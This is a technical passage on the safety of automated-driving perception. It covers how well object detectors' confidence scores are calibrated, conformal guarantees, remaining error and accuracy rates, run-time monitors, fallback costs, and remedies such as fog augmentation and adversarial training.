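| Isotonic regression per class | 3.0 | 38.3 | 1.9 | 54.5 |

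Dropout and the ensemble made calibration and detection slightly worse. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the step that matches boxes from different runs, which tended to merge neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. The result is therefore evidence against these methods in crowded scenes, but weaker evidence against using them in image classifiers, which have no boxes to match. *VOLTA* (2026) cites earlier work in which ensembles clearly outperformed dropout on unfamiliar inputs.

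netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), from a project funded by an Austrian grant programme, reports a similar result for a small YOLO detector. The project trained the detector on images of mostly clear weather and tested it on other driving images, some with added fog or rain. The plain detector's confidence score separated right boxes from wrong ones better than dropout, a partial ensemble or evidential learning on all four measures. On an ordinary processor, the plain detector handled about 21 images a second, the evidential version 19, the ensemble 16 and dropout fewer than 7. The four measures test whether wrong boxes get lower scores than right ones, and a detector can do well on them even if boxes scored 0.8 aren't right 80% of the time.

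Kuzucu and colleagues compared corrections applied after training with methods that add a calibration term to the training loss. On everyday photographs, the detector Deformable DETR had a calibration error of 12.8%. The best of the training methods reduced this to 8.7%, while two corrections applied after training, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, reduced it to 0.9% and 1.3%. They also found that some published gains came from comparisons with poorly trained baselines. On street scenes, training the ordinary detector for longer and on larger images cut its error from 13.8% to 2.9%. The detector with the added calibration term, trained in the same way, had an error of 4.0%.

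This is a reason for caution about the worst results in Mahin and colleagues' study, which came from DETR, a related detector with an ECE of 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night. DETR's mAP in clear weather was only 0.28, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for the other four detectors, so its poor calibration may be due more to that training run than to its design.

### Position, size and the box itself

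A detector's calibration can vary with a box's position and size. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) therefore groups detections by horizontal position, vertical position, width and height as well as score. This would expose the problem with the distant pedestrians in the earlier example, because their boxes are small. But five bins for each of the five quantities make 3,125 groups, many of which will contain few or no boxes. For a safety requirement, a few distance bands are more practical.

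Detectors that find objects equally well can differ in calibration. *Beyond Classification* (2023) compared two detectors with the same average precision for medium-sized objects and found that one was clearly better calibrated for them. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) corrects scores according to box size and warns that a correction fitted on training images doesn't make a detector well calibrated on new ones.

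A confidence score can mean the chance that a box is right or how well the box fits the object. Kuzucu and colleagues found that correcting the score for one meaning can make it less accurate for the other. When they fitted Platt scaling to the chance of being right, the error on a measure that also accounts for fit rose from 13.2% to 16.3%. A requirement for prediction certainty should therefore specify which meaning the planner needs.

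If the planner must allow for errors in a box, it needs a separate uncertainty for position and size. Testers can check this uncertainty by counting how often the true values fall within the reported range. For example, if the detector reports a standard deviation of 0.5 metres for the centre of each car, and its errors follow a normal distribution, about 68% of the true centres should lie within 0.5 metres of the predicted centres in each direction. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared the expected and actual percentages at every level from 0% to 100%. For the camera detector, the learned standard deviations were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and by 1.7 points after a separate correction for each class. The spread of boxes was off by 35.9 points with dropout and 28.9 points with the ensemble.

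The many measures for this kind of uncertainty often disagree. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2025) found that the same correction can count as an improvement under one measure and a deterioration under another. A developer could therefore pick the measure that shows an improvement, unless it is named before the test. Wibbeke and colleagues consider the expected normalized calibration error, which compares predicted with actual error sizes group by group, one of the two most dependable measures.

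### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or a set of labels, and guarantees how often it contains the truth. It works with any trained model. For one edge of a box, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the detector on labelled images that it did not see in training, and measure how far the edge is from its true position in n boxes.
2. Choose the share α of errors to tolerate, such as 10%.
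3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 boxes and α = 0.1, this is the 900th.
4. Add and subtract that error, say 12 pixels, around the edge in every new box.

The guarantee is that

P(true position lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α

Each of a box's four edges may fall outside its range 10% of the time, so the guarantee for the whole box is only 60%. To guarantee 90%, engineers have to set α to 0.025 for each edge, which widens the ranges. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti et al., 2026) tested α = 0.1 per edge on three driving datasets and found that 72% to 75% of the true boxes lay entirely within the ranges. This is above the guaranteed 60%, partly because a detector that misplaces one edge often misplaces another.

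A fixed margin of 12 pixels is small compared with a nearby truck's box but more than doubles the width of a distant pedestrian's box. Ries and colleagues therefore also scaled the margin by the detector's learned standard deviation. On one dataset, this raised the average overlap between the enlarged box and the true one from 75% to 80% but lowered the share of true boxes within the ranges from 75% to 72%.

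The probability in the guarantee is an average over all calibration sets and all new boxes, so it is not guaranteed for each group of objects separately. For example, if 80% of pedestrians are near, the range can be right for 97.5% of near pedestrians but only 60% of distant ones and still be right for 90% overall. Engineers can calibrate each group separately if they have enough data and can tell which group a new object belongs to. The guarantee also covers only objects the detector has found, because a missed pedestrian has no box edges to measure.

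The main assumption of conformal prediction is exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. Driving breaks this assumption. A calibration set may contain 1% foggy images, but a car that enters a fog bank receives only foggy images for the next ten minutes. Moving to another city or changing the camera also breaks it. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that such violations are common and can make the ranges contain the true value less often than the stated rate.

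This is easy to overlook with Ries and colleagues' third dataset. Their detector had learned from a different dataset, which they describe as a distribution shift, but they drew the calibration and test boxes at random from the same new dataset, so the assumption still held between the two. The result shows that conformal prediction can work with a detector in unfamiliar surroundings if engineers have labelled data from there, but not what happens without such data.

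### Objects without a score

Every calibration measure described so far is calculated from the boxes that a detector outputs, so it does not account for objects the detector misses. In Mahin and colleagues' tests, one YOLO detector found 55% of pedestrians in clear weather but only 36% at night. The share of its pedestrian boxes that were right hardly changed (75% and 74%), and its ECE across all classes improved from 0.021 to 0.014.

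One way to include missed objects is to calibrate the score threshold itself, using a variant of the conformal method called conformal risk control. Taylor and colleagues calculate R(τ), the average share of objects per image that the detector misses at threshold τ. They then choose the highest threshold for which

[n ÷ (n + 1)] × R(τ) + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration images. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of objects in the calibration images. The expected share of missed objects in a new image from the same conditions is then at most 20%. This is still an average over images, so the detector could miss the same pedestrian in every frame.

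The guarantee also depends on the weather, so Taylor and colleagues needed a separate threshold for each condition. The car would then have to identify the current weather, but their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog. If the detector produces no box for too many objects, even at the lowest score, no threshold can meet the limit.

Guaranteeing the threshold, the box and the label together can make the output so vague that a planner could hardly act on it. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), a detector kept about 26 boxes per image, with 12 to 23 possible labels for each.

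Another approach is to estimate uncertainty for the whole image. *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) proposes flagging a doubtful scene for a person to handle. This can help in dense fog, where the entire image looks unusual, but probably not when the detector misses one child in a clear image.

### When conditions change

A correction fitted in one set of conditions may not work in another. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), classifiers for handwritten and printed digits had a calibration error of about 1.5% on the kinds of image used to calibrate them and 16.2% on a different collection. Kuzucu and colleagues found that a badly matched correction can be worse than none. Their detector's error was 12.8% with the original scores, 1.3% after isotonic regression fitted on a matching set of photographs, and 14.2% when the regression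 was fitted on a different set.

Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted their corrections on ordinary drives and then tested them on disturbed sensor data. With isotonic regression for each class, the error in the camera detector's scores rose from 3.0% to 7.4%, and the error in the lidar detector's scores rose from 1.9% to 7.1%. The uncorrected scores had errors of 13.0% and 22.5%, so the correction still helped, but the error measured in good conditions understated the error in bad ones by a factor of two to four.

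The kind of disturbance also affects calibration. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on clear street scenes and measured how far the confidence scores were from the boxes' actual overlap with the objects. The error was 9.0% on clear images, 10.0% in artificial fog and 16.4% under a mixture of other disturbances. The fog made detection much worse but barely changed the calibration error.

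Beemelmanns and colleagues adapt a correction to each detected object according to how familiar the object is. They estimate familiarity by comparing the network's internal description of the object with those of correctly detected training objects. The less familiar the object, the further the correction can depart from its usual value. On disturbed data, this lowered the camera detector's error only from 7.4% to 7.2%. The error fell more, from 5.1% to 3.6%, when they trained and calibrated the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. The more accurate of their two familiarity estimates takes 9 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, more than a quarter of the time available for each image at 30 images a second.

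Checking any of these corrections in a new place requires labelled images from that place. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used outside their training conditions, notes that recalibrating without such labels is difficult. Scores can also become too low as well as too high, according to the survey, and the errors differ by class and object size. Lowering all scores in bad weather as a precaution could therefore make a car discard pedestrians that its detector had found correctly.

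## Deciding when a prediction is certain enough to act on

Even an accurate confidence score doesn't determine what the car should do. If 60% of the boxes that a detector scores at 0.6 contain a pedestrian, the car must still choose how to respond to the next box with that score.

When a bounding box is doubtful, the car can accept it and plan around it, or wait for confirmation from another sensor or later images. It can also slow down to gain time, or hand over control to a fallback, such as a human driver, an automatic stop or simpler, verified software. The right choice depends on the distance as well as the confidence score. At 50 km/h, a car with a doubtful box 80 metres ahead has 2.3 seconds, or about 69 images, to gather more evidence before it has to begin comfortable braking. If the box first appears 40 metres ahead, the car has no time to wait.

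### Remaining error and remaining accuracy

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) proposed two measures for a system that enters a fallback mode when its model is uncertain. A prediction counts as certain if its confidence is above a set threshold. The remaining error rate (RER) is the share of all inputs on which the model is certain and wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate (RAR) is the share on which it is certain and right. The RAR has to be high as well as the RER low, because a model that was never certain would have an RER of zero but the car would never leave fallback mode.

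For example, a test of 10,000 inputs might give these results:

| | Certain | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,300 | 400 |
| Wrong | 60 | 240 |

RER = 60 ÷ 10,000 = 0.6%

RAR = 9,300 ÷ 10,000 = 93%

Fallback rate = (400 + 240) ÷ 10,000 = 6.4%

Diagnostic coverage = 240 ÷ (240 + 60) = 80%

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous errors that a run-time check detects. Here, the check is the threshold, and all 300 errors count as dangerous. The RER is the model's overall error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the check misses, or 3% × 20%. Halving the model's error rate would therefore reduce the RER as much as raising the coverage from 80% to 90%.

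Later papers describe the RAR in different words. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) keeps the original meaning, a proportion of all inputs. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) calls it the fraction of "certain and correct results", which a reader could take to mean the share of certain results that are correct. In the example, that share is 99.4%. A requirement that mentions the RAR should therefore include the formula.

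Moving the threshold changes all four numbers. With invented but plausible counts, the same model might give:

| Threshold | Certain and wrong | RER | RAR | Fallback rate | Diagnostic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 1.5% | 96% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 0.6% | 93% | 6.4% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.3% | 87% | 12.7% | 90% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 catches 90 more errors but sends 300 more correct predictions to the fallback, about three for each error caught. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 catches only 30 more errors and sends another 600 correct predictions to the fallback, or 20 for each error caught.

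All these rates are per input. With one prediction per image and 30 images a second, an RER of 0.6% means about 650 confident errors an hour. Whether any of them endangers someone depends on how many occur in a row and what the car is doing at the time.

### The 2020 benchmark

Henne and colleagues compared five ways of estimating confidence: softmax scores, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 runs, an ensemble of seven networks, evidential learning, and an extra output that learns to predict confidence. They used a six-layer network and a larger one, VGG16. The three datasets were handwritten digits, small photographs of ten kinds of object, and German traffic signs in 43 classes.

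On the traffic signs, the ensemble had the best combination of RER and RAR. Dropout, learned confidence and plain softmax performed similarly. Softmax did better than the researchers had expected, but the other methods could reach a lower RER. Evidential learning performed so poorly on the signs that the researchers left it out of the comparison.

On the small photographs, which were harder, a threshold could reduce the RER from almost 12% to 2%, but only by lowering the RAR to 75%. The other 23% of images would have put a car into fallback mode.

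The benchmark is a useful way to compare methods, but its ranking is weak evidence of how they would perform in a modern car. The researchers mostly used the small network but ran learned confidence on VGG16, so it is hard to tell whether differences in the results come from the method or the network. On the small photographs, softmax scores from VGG16 were much less useful than those from the small network. The researchers also tested only classifiers, and in the later tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, an ensemble made driving detectors slightly worse.

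### Rejecting uncertain detections on the road

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) applies thresholds to lidar detections of cars. Patel and Jung trained four copies of a detector on each of two public driving datasets. Their system rejected a detection if the copies disagreed too much about the box or if the copies' average confidence was too low. They aimed to keep the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames, to at most 1%. This measure differs from the RER, which divides by all inputs rather than only the accepted ones.

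When a threshold chosen in one condition still met the 1% limit in another, it kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen and applied in the same condition did little better, keeping a median of at most 33%.

A threshold can also stop working when conditions change. With a looser limit of 10%, one threshold chosen in clear weather let the average share of wrong detections rise from 9% to 17% in rain, because the rainy scenes contained more wrong detections, spread differently over the frames. The uncertainty values still separated right from wrong detections slightly better in rain than in clear weather. This is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a random wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a random right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was 0.84 in clear weather and 0.86 in rain, so a developer who checked only that measure would have missed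 the problem.

These results treat every frame as independent, which Patel and Jung consider unjustified because neighbouring frames show the same cars. When they counted whole recordings instead, neither dataset had enough to show whether any threshold met the 1% limit. That takes at least 299 independent recordings to choose the threshold and 368 to test it, all without a false detection. One dataset had 150 recordings for both purposes and the other had 45. The detectors were also weak. On one dataset, their combined detections matched only 40% of the marked cars. A better detector might keep far more correct detections at the same limit.

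The effect of rejecting a prediction depends on the system's design. In Henne and colleagues' design, an uncertain prediction puts the car into fallback mode. In Patel and Jung's, the rejected detection is not passed to the planner, so the planner can miss a real car. Patel and Jung therefore ask for a second target, a minimum share of real cars that reach the planner. A planner could avoid some of this loss by keeping uncertain detections as possible obstacles.

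### Faults, coverage and a planned reaction

In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) argue that no technique can make a neural network safe by itself, because only a complete system, such as a car, can be safe or unsafe. Researchers at the time often justified work on uncertainty by saying that safety-critical systems need it, which Aravantinos and Schlicht found too vague.

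When engineers cannot prevent failures, they deal with them at run time. They list the possible faults, design a check to detect each one, and plan how the system will react. An uncertainty estimate can serve as the check, but it affects safety only when combined with the fault list and the planned reaction. Engineers also have to measure the estimate's diagnostic coverage.

The list of faults has to be specific. Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest entries such as "pedestrian mistaken for a car" or a heading that is wrong by less than 5 degrees. Coverage can be high overall but low for the fault that matters most. The 300 errors in the earlier example might be 260 cars mistaken for trucks and 40 pedestrians mistaken for posts. If the check catches 234 of the car errors and six of the pedestrian errors, its coverage is still 80% overall, but only 15% for pedestrians.

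A fault is either present or absent, so Aravantinos and Schlicht treat the continuous uncertainty value only as a means of detecting it. They suggest that developers set a threshold for each fault and count how many faults it catches on a test set, rather than try to interpret a value of 0.7. Counting detected faults is much easier than checking the uncertainty value itself, and it gives safety engineers the information they need.

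Diagnostic coverage needs to appear next to the fallback rate because a check that rejects every prediction has 100% coverage. Coverage also depends on the test data as much as calibration does.

Run-time checks traditionally deal with random hardware failures, while a software error recurs whenever the input is repeated. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that neural networks are software with a form of random failure, because shifting a pedestrian slightly in the image can change the output unpredictably. But repeating the measurement helps less than it would with hardware, because a detector's misses tend to come in clusters, while a random chip glitch usually disappears on the next attempt.

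The continuous value is still useful when one kind of error is much worse than another. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, and braking would prevent the collision, the car should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds about 0.1%, far below the usual threshold of 50%. However, hardly any detectors produce scores accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, and a car that followed this rule would brake almost constantly. Developers can instead use calibrated scores to choose candidate thresholds, then accept or reject each one based on its measured coverage and false alarms.

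### Objects that raise no alarm

A confidence threshold cannot catch a pedestrian if the detector produces no box for them. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested whether low scores elsewhere in the scene could warn of such a miss. They ran a lidar detector on 6,019 frames from city driving, and in 15% of them it missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car.

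An alarm based on the highest score in each frame had an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects overall, and so are more likely to contain one with a very high score. A detector can therefore miss a cyclist on a crowded street while giving other objects high scores.

Their own monitor, TRIM, looks at the values inside the detector's network over four successive frames. It reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used one frame. The false alarms increase quickly as the monitor catches more misses:

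| Frames with a miss that raise an alarm | Other frames that raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 80% setting, 1,000 frames would produce about 122 justified alarms and 425 false ones. The frames are half a second apart, so the car would receive almost one false alarm a second. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend TRIM only as an additional signal.

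*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports better results on everyday photographs. Its monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose image network, and rejects images in which the detector has probably missed a person. Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images. In images with rain, snow or fog, the improvement was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor does not find the missing people, so a car would still need to react safely to every rejected image. The monitor also has to run a second large network, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay.

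A second sensor can detect an object that the first one misses, but developers have to decide what the car should do when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5% of pedestrians, independently of each other, and each report one false obstacle an hour, at different times. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses 0.25% of pedestrians and brakes needlessly twice an hour. If it brakes only when both report one, the false alarms almost disappear, but it misses 9.75% of pedestrians. Confidence scores can help to resolve these disagreements. Aravantinos and Schlicht mention this use but leave it for later work.

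Monitors can also check whether detections are consistent over time. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors that look for flickering, because a real object should not keep appearing and disappearing in successive frames. These monitors can detect an interrupted track, but they miss a pedestrian whom the detector never finds. Other monitors in the survey compare a camera model's output with lidar points or the view from a second camera, which can reveal an obstacle that the first camera's detector never reported.

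### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection checks at run time for inputs unlike the training data. One simple method stores the network's internal description of each training image and measures how far a new image's description is from the nearest stored ones. Another trains a second network to compress and rebuild ordinary images, and flags any new image it rebuilds badly.

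However, unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of error, since a detector may recognise a pedestrian in a strange costume and miss one in an ordinary coat. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue for judging monitors by how well they detect the model's actual errors. They report that, judged this way, most monitors based on unfamiliarity produce many false alarms and miss many errors.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well three standard out-of-distribution methods predict that a detector will miss a person. On familiar kinds of photograph, the methods had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. Using them to reject images raised the detector's success rate on the accepted images from 64.3% to at most 65.5%. The researchers' own monitor had an advantage in the comparison because it was trained on labelled examples of misses, while the standard methods were given only images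 without misses. On pencil sketches, which were an unfamiliar kind of image, two of the standard methods outperformed it.

These methods suit the narrower task of noticing when the car has left the conditions its developers planned for. For this task, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) requires them to recognise both single unusual inputs and gradual changes across many inputs. The paper treats the methods as one part of a monitor that also checks the sensor data and the model's response time.

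### Estimating uncertainty from the conditions

An uncertainty wrapper is separate software that uses the current conditions, not the model's internals, to estimate the chance that the model is wrong. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works for traffic signs. A decision tree divides labelled test images by conditions such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. The model might, for example, be wrong on 2% of images in dry daylight and 15% in rain at night. On the road, the wrapper reports the error rate for the current conditions, with a margin to allow for the limited number of test images. It also checks, for instance by GPS, whether the car is somewhere the model is meant to work.

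An engineer can read and question the tree, which is hard to do with a neural network's score. But the wrapper depends on reliable information about the conditions, and it gives two pedestrians in the same rain the same estimate unless the tree also includes something that distinguishes them, such as distance.

A system that combines several images of one sign also needs a single estimate of the chance of error. If the estimates for three images are 10%, 20% and 30%, multiplying them gives 0.6%, but this is correct only if the errors are independent, and mud on the lens could cause all three. Taking the lowest value, 10%, favours estimates that are too optimistic, while taking the highest, 30%, loses the benefit of having three images. Groß and colleagues instead use a second decision tree whose inputs describe the whole sequence, including the number of images and how many support the combined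 answer.

The test used recordings of cars approaching 1,307 traffic signs, with artificial rain, dirt and blur chosen to match German weather records. Combining the images made the answers more accurate, and the information about the sequence improved the uncertainty estimates. Every test image showed a sign, so the results do not cover signs that a detector fails to find.

### Planners that take uncertainty as input

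A planner can use uncertainty to adjust its behaviour gradually. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) describes one design that replaces an output with a safe value when the uncertainty is too high, and another that chooses a larger safety margin. Adaptive versions of both accept more uncertainty when the situation is less dangerous. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) similarly proposes assuming a higher risk when perception is uncertain and adjusting quantities such as the distance between vehicles.

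For example, a planner might keep 1 metre from a pedestrian's estimated position, plus twice the standard deviation that the detector reports. If the detector reports 0.5 metres, the planner keeps 2 metres away. If the errors are normally distributed with that standard deviation, the pedestrian is less than 1 metre from the car's path in only about 2% of cases. If the true standard deviation is 1 metre, this rises to 16%. An overconfident detector therefore makes the planner leave too little room, even though the planning software works as intended.

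*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out a circularity in adaptive designs. A car might accept doubtful predictions because its perception model detects no pedestrians nearby, but that model's predictions are the ones in doubt. The judgement that a situation is harmless needs to come from another source, such as a map or a separate sensor.

Evidence that these planners reduce crashes is scarce. According to Ferreira and colleagues, most studies of monitors do not investigate what the system should do after an alarm. One exception is a simulation of an aircraft taxiing with a neural network, in which several monitors together kept the aircraft on the runway throughout the test set. A runway is much simpler than a street, and a slowly taxiing aircraft can usually stop safely.

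### The cost of false alarms

The case for a low RER depends on the fallback being safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a car that slows down and stops. Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway, and that handing control to a driver is dangerous when the driver must react quickly. They also note that simple fallback software is hard to design for cameras, because it too would need a trained model to understand the images.

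A false alarm can cause harm as well as inconvenience. If a check prevents one collision per million kilometres but causes hard braking 500 times over the same distance, and one in 200 of those events leads to a rear-end collision, the check causes 2.5 collisions for each one it prevents. The collisions may differ in severity, so the comparison has to include injuries as well as the number of collisions. Gentle slowing is less risky than hard braking and suits uncertain detections of objects that are still far away.

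Waiting for several uncertain predictions in a row before reacting reduces false alarms. In the example with a fallback rate of 6.4%, a car that reacted to every uncertain prediction would do so about twice a second. If it waited for five in a row, and uncertain predictions occurred independently, it would react about once in nine hours. At 50 km/h, the car travels only 2.3 metres in the time it takes to capture five images. But uncertain predictions tend to occur in clusters, for instance in heavy rain, and the car might then remain in fallback mode for the whole shower.

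Developers can measure the balance between dangerous events prevented and unnecessary interventions by running the same simulated drives with and without the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues describe experiments of this kind that count both. The monitored runs need to include the car's full reaction and the traffic behind it, since a test that ends at the alarm would miss rear-end collisions.

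## Improving the model and measuring again

Run-time checks limit the harm a perception model's errors can cause, but every false alarm has drawbacks, and the checks raise no alarm for some of the pedestrians the model misses. If the remaining errors exceed the limits in the requirements, developers have to change the model. Burton describes this work as a cycle in which engineers measure the model's weaknesses, choose remedies, and measure again until the results support a convincing safety argument.

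### From a failed test to its cause

A detector may miss too many pedestrians in fog because its training images contain too little fog or too few distant pedestrians, or because some of their labels are wrong. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the miss rate alone is not enough to identify the cause.

Gauerhof looked for the causes of a detector's errors by collecting video sequences in which it had missed pedestrians or reported ones that weren't there, and checking what those sequences had in common. Successive images differ little, so an error that recurs throughout a sequence suggests that the detector has learned a wrong association. She identified ten categories of error with known triggering conditions and proposed adding training images for each category.

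A feature shared by many errors may not be their cause. If many missed pedestrians carry umbrellas, for example, the cause may be the rain. The team can check this by comparing how often the model misses people with and without umbrellas in equally heavy rain before it spends money on pictures of umbrellas.

This work needs several kinds of expertise. In an arrangement known as an evidence workstream, four roles share it:

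- The method developer implements the remedy and specifies the data it needs.
- The data engineer manages the dataset and checks that it is large enough for a statistically meaningful result.
- The test engineer specifies how to measure whether the remedy works.
- The safety engineer decides whether the result is valid evidence for the safety case.

The safety engineer and the method developer keep a catalogue of remedies for each insufficiency, and they design the test before anyone implements the remedy. If the remedy falls short, they combine it with another or try the next one. The method developer also runs the tests, which creates a conflict of interest, so it makes sense for the safety engineer to control access to the final test images.

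### Matching remedies to causes

Burton gives an example of such a catalogue for a pedestrian detector. These are five of its entries, slightly simplified:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Remedy before release | Metric | Check while driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Coverage of the ODD | None |
| Wrong label | Unreliable confidence scores | Uncalibrated softmax values | Temperature scaling | RER and RAR | None |
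| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training | Robustness to adversarial and other disturbances | Robustness certificates |
| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Coverage of the ODD | Comparison with other sensor data |
| False pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Distribution shift | None | None | Out-of-distribution detection |

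In the table, engineers must state why they expect a remedy to work and how they will measure it. Some of the metrics are not enough on their own. ODD coverage, for example, describes the training images, and a detector can still miss people in fog after the team has filled every gap in the data. The team therefore also needs the miss rate in each condition.

The remaining error and accuracy rates are a weak test of temperature scaling. With sigmoid scores, scaling doesn't change how the boxes of a class rank by score, so the team could get any resulting combination of the two rates without scaling, by moving the threshold. The calibration error measures the effect of scaling directly.

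### Collecting and altering training images

The most direct way to fill a gap in the training data is to collect the missing images. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes an indoor robot that failed in 46% of test runs, often near featureless walls and thin objects. Training on 40,000 extra samples from such places reduced the failure rate to 18%, while the same number of samples collected evenly reduced it only to 34%. Failures on the road are much rarer, so a driving team would have to search far more data to find as many useful examples.

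Simulation can supply some of them. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method for situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. Developers first generate equal numbers of scenarios for each combination of conditions and difficulty. After each round of training, they measure the failure rate for each combination and use it to decide how many new scenarios of that kind to generate.

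Other methods select the images the model is most uncertain about. Gauerhof found hardly any research on whether this improves performance in difficult or safety-critical situations. It may not, because a detector can miss a pedestrian without any sign of uncertainty.

Augmentation alters existing images instead. AugMix, a common method, applies random chains of simple operations, such as rotation or a change of contrast, to copies of an image and blends the results with the original. During training, it also penalises the model for giving different predictions for the original and the blended versions. AugMix was designed for classifiers, so when it is used to train a detector, any operation that moves an object must also move its bounding box.

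Artificial fog is a more specific form of augmentation. Mohamed and Huang trained one detector on 270,000 clear images and another on the same images with fog of five densities. They report these mAP values:

| Training images | Test: clear | Test: artificial fog of mixed density | Test: real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.335 | 0.249 | 0.065 |
| Artificial fog | 0.308 | 0.312 | 0.059 |

Training with fog recovered most of the performance lost in artificial fog but did not help in real fog. The real images came from another dataset, recorded in different places, which probably explains part of the very low scores in the last column. A detector that Mohamed and Huang trained on roughly 800 of those real images scored 0.255 on the held-out ones, higher than training on 270,000 artificial images achieved.

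Performance in clear weather also fell unevenly, with average precision down 6% for vehicles and 13% for cyclists. The second detector had been trained on no clear driving images, so a mixture might have reduced the drop, but other studies of mixed training also found one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports a clear-weather drop of 9.1% for a drone detector. It also cites a detector for road scenes that combines lidar and camera. Fog lowered that detector's score by 42.67 points, and mixed training recovered 26.72 of them, with a clear-weather drop of 8.23%.

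### Adversarial training and new architectures

Adversarial training prepares a model for the worst small change to each image. It looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ max L(w, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all changes δ up to size ε

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss. In each step, the computer searches for the change to x that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

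Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *FrameShield* (2025) cites a common image classifier whose accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.8%. For object detectors, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reviews several forms of adversarial training and finds that all of them reduce accuracy.

A team can control this loss of accuracy by setting a limit on it in advance. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) sets a limit of 5 points for two models that recognise a place from a photograph. Ordinary adversarial training lowered their accuracy on clean images by 9.5 and 6.9 points within three passes through the data, so no version stayed within the limit. A modified method stayed within it and reached robust scores of 47.3 and 55.3. Ordinary training eventually reached higher robust scores,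 56.1 and 58.3, but only after losing at least 13 points on clean images. A team that looked only at robustness would have chosen the ordinary method.

The training also has to match the expected attack. *PBCAT* (2025) trains detectors on images with altered patches, which resemble a sticker more closely than faint changes to every pixel do. Under one patch attack, a detector trained this way found people with an average precision of 58.0%, about 28 points higher than one trained on faint changes. Neither kind of training is an obvious remedy for fog, because resistance to small pixel changes poorly predicted resistance to haze in the tests by Paterson and colleagues.

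A different architecture can avoid some of the loss. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* describes RobustDet, a detector that adapts its weights to whether an image seems genuine or manipulated. It outperformed the adversarially trained detectors on both kinds of image, but its mAP was at least 20 points lower on manipulated images than on genuine ones. *AdROD* (2026) presents a detector that is about as accurate on ordinary photographs as an unprotected one. But the version with strong robustness takes about 13 times as long to run. It handles 5.4 images a second on a small computer of the kind used in robots and vehicles, so a car at 50 km/h would travel 2.6 metres between results.

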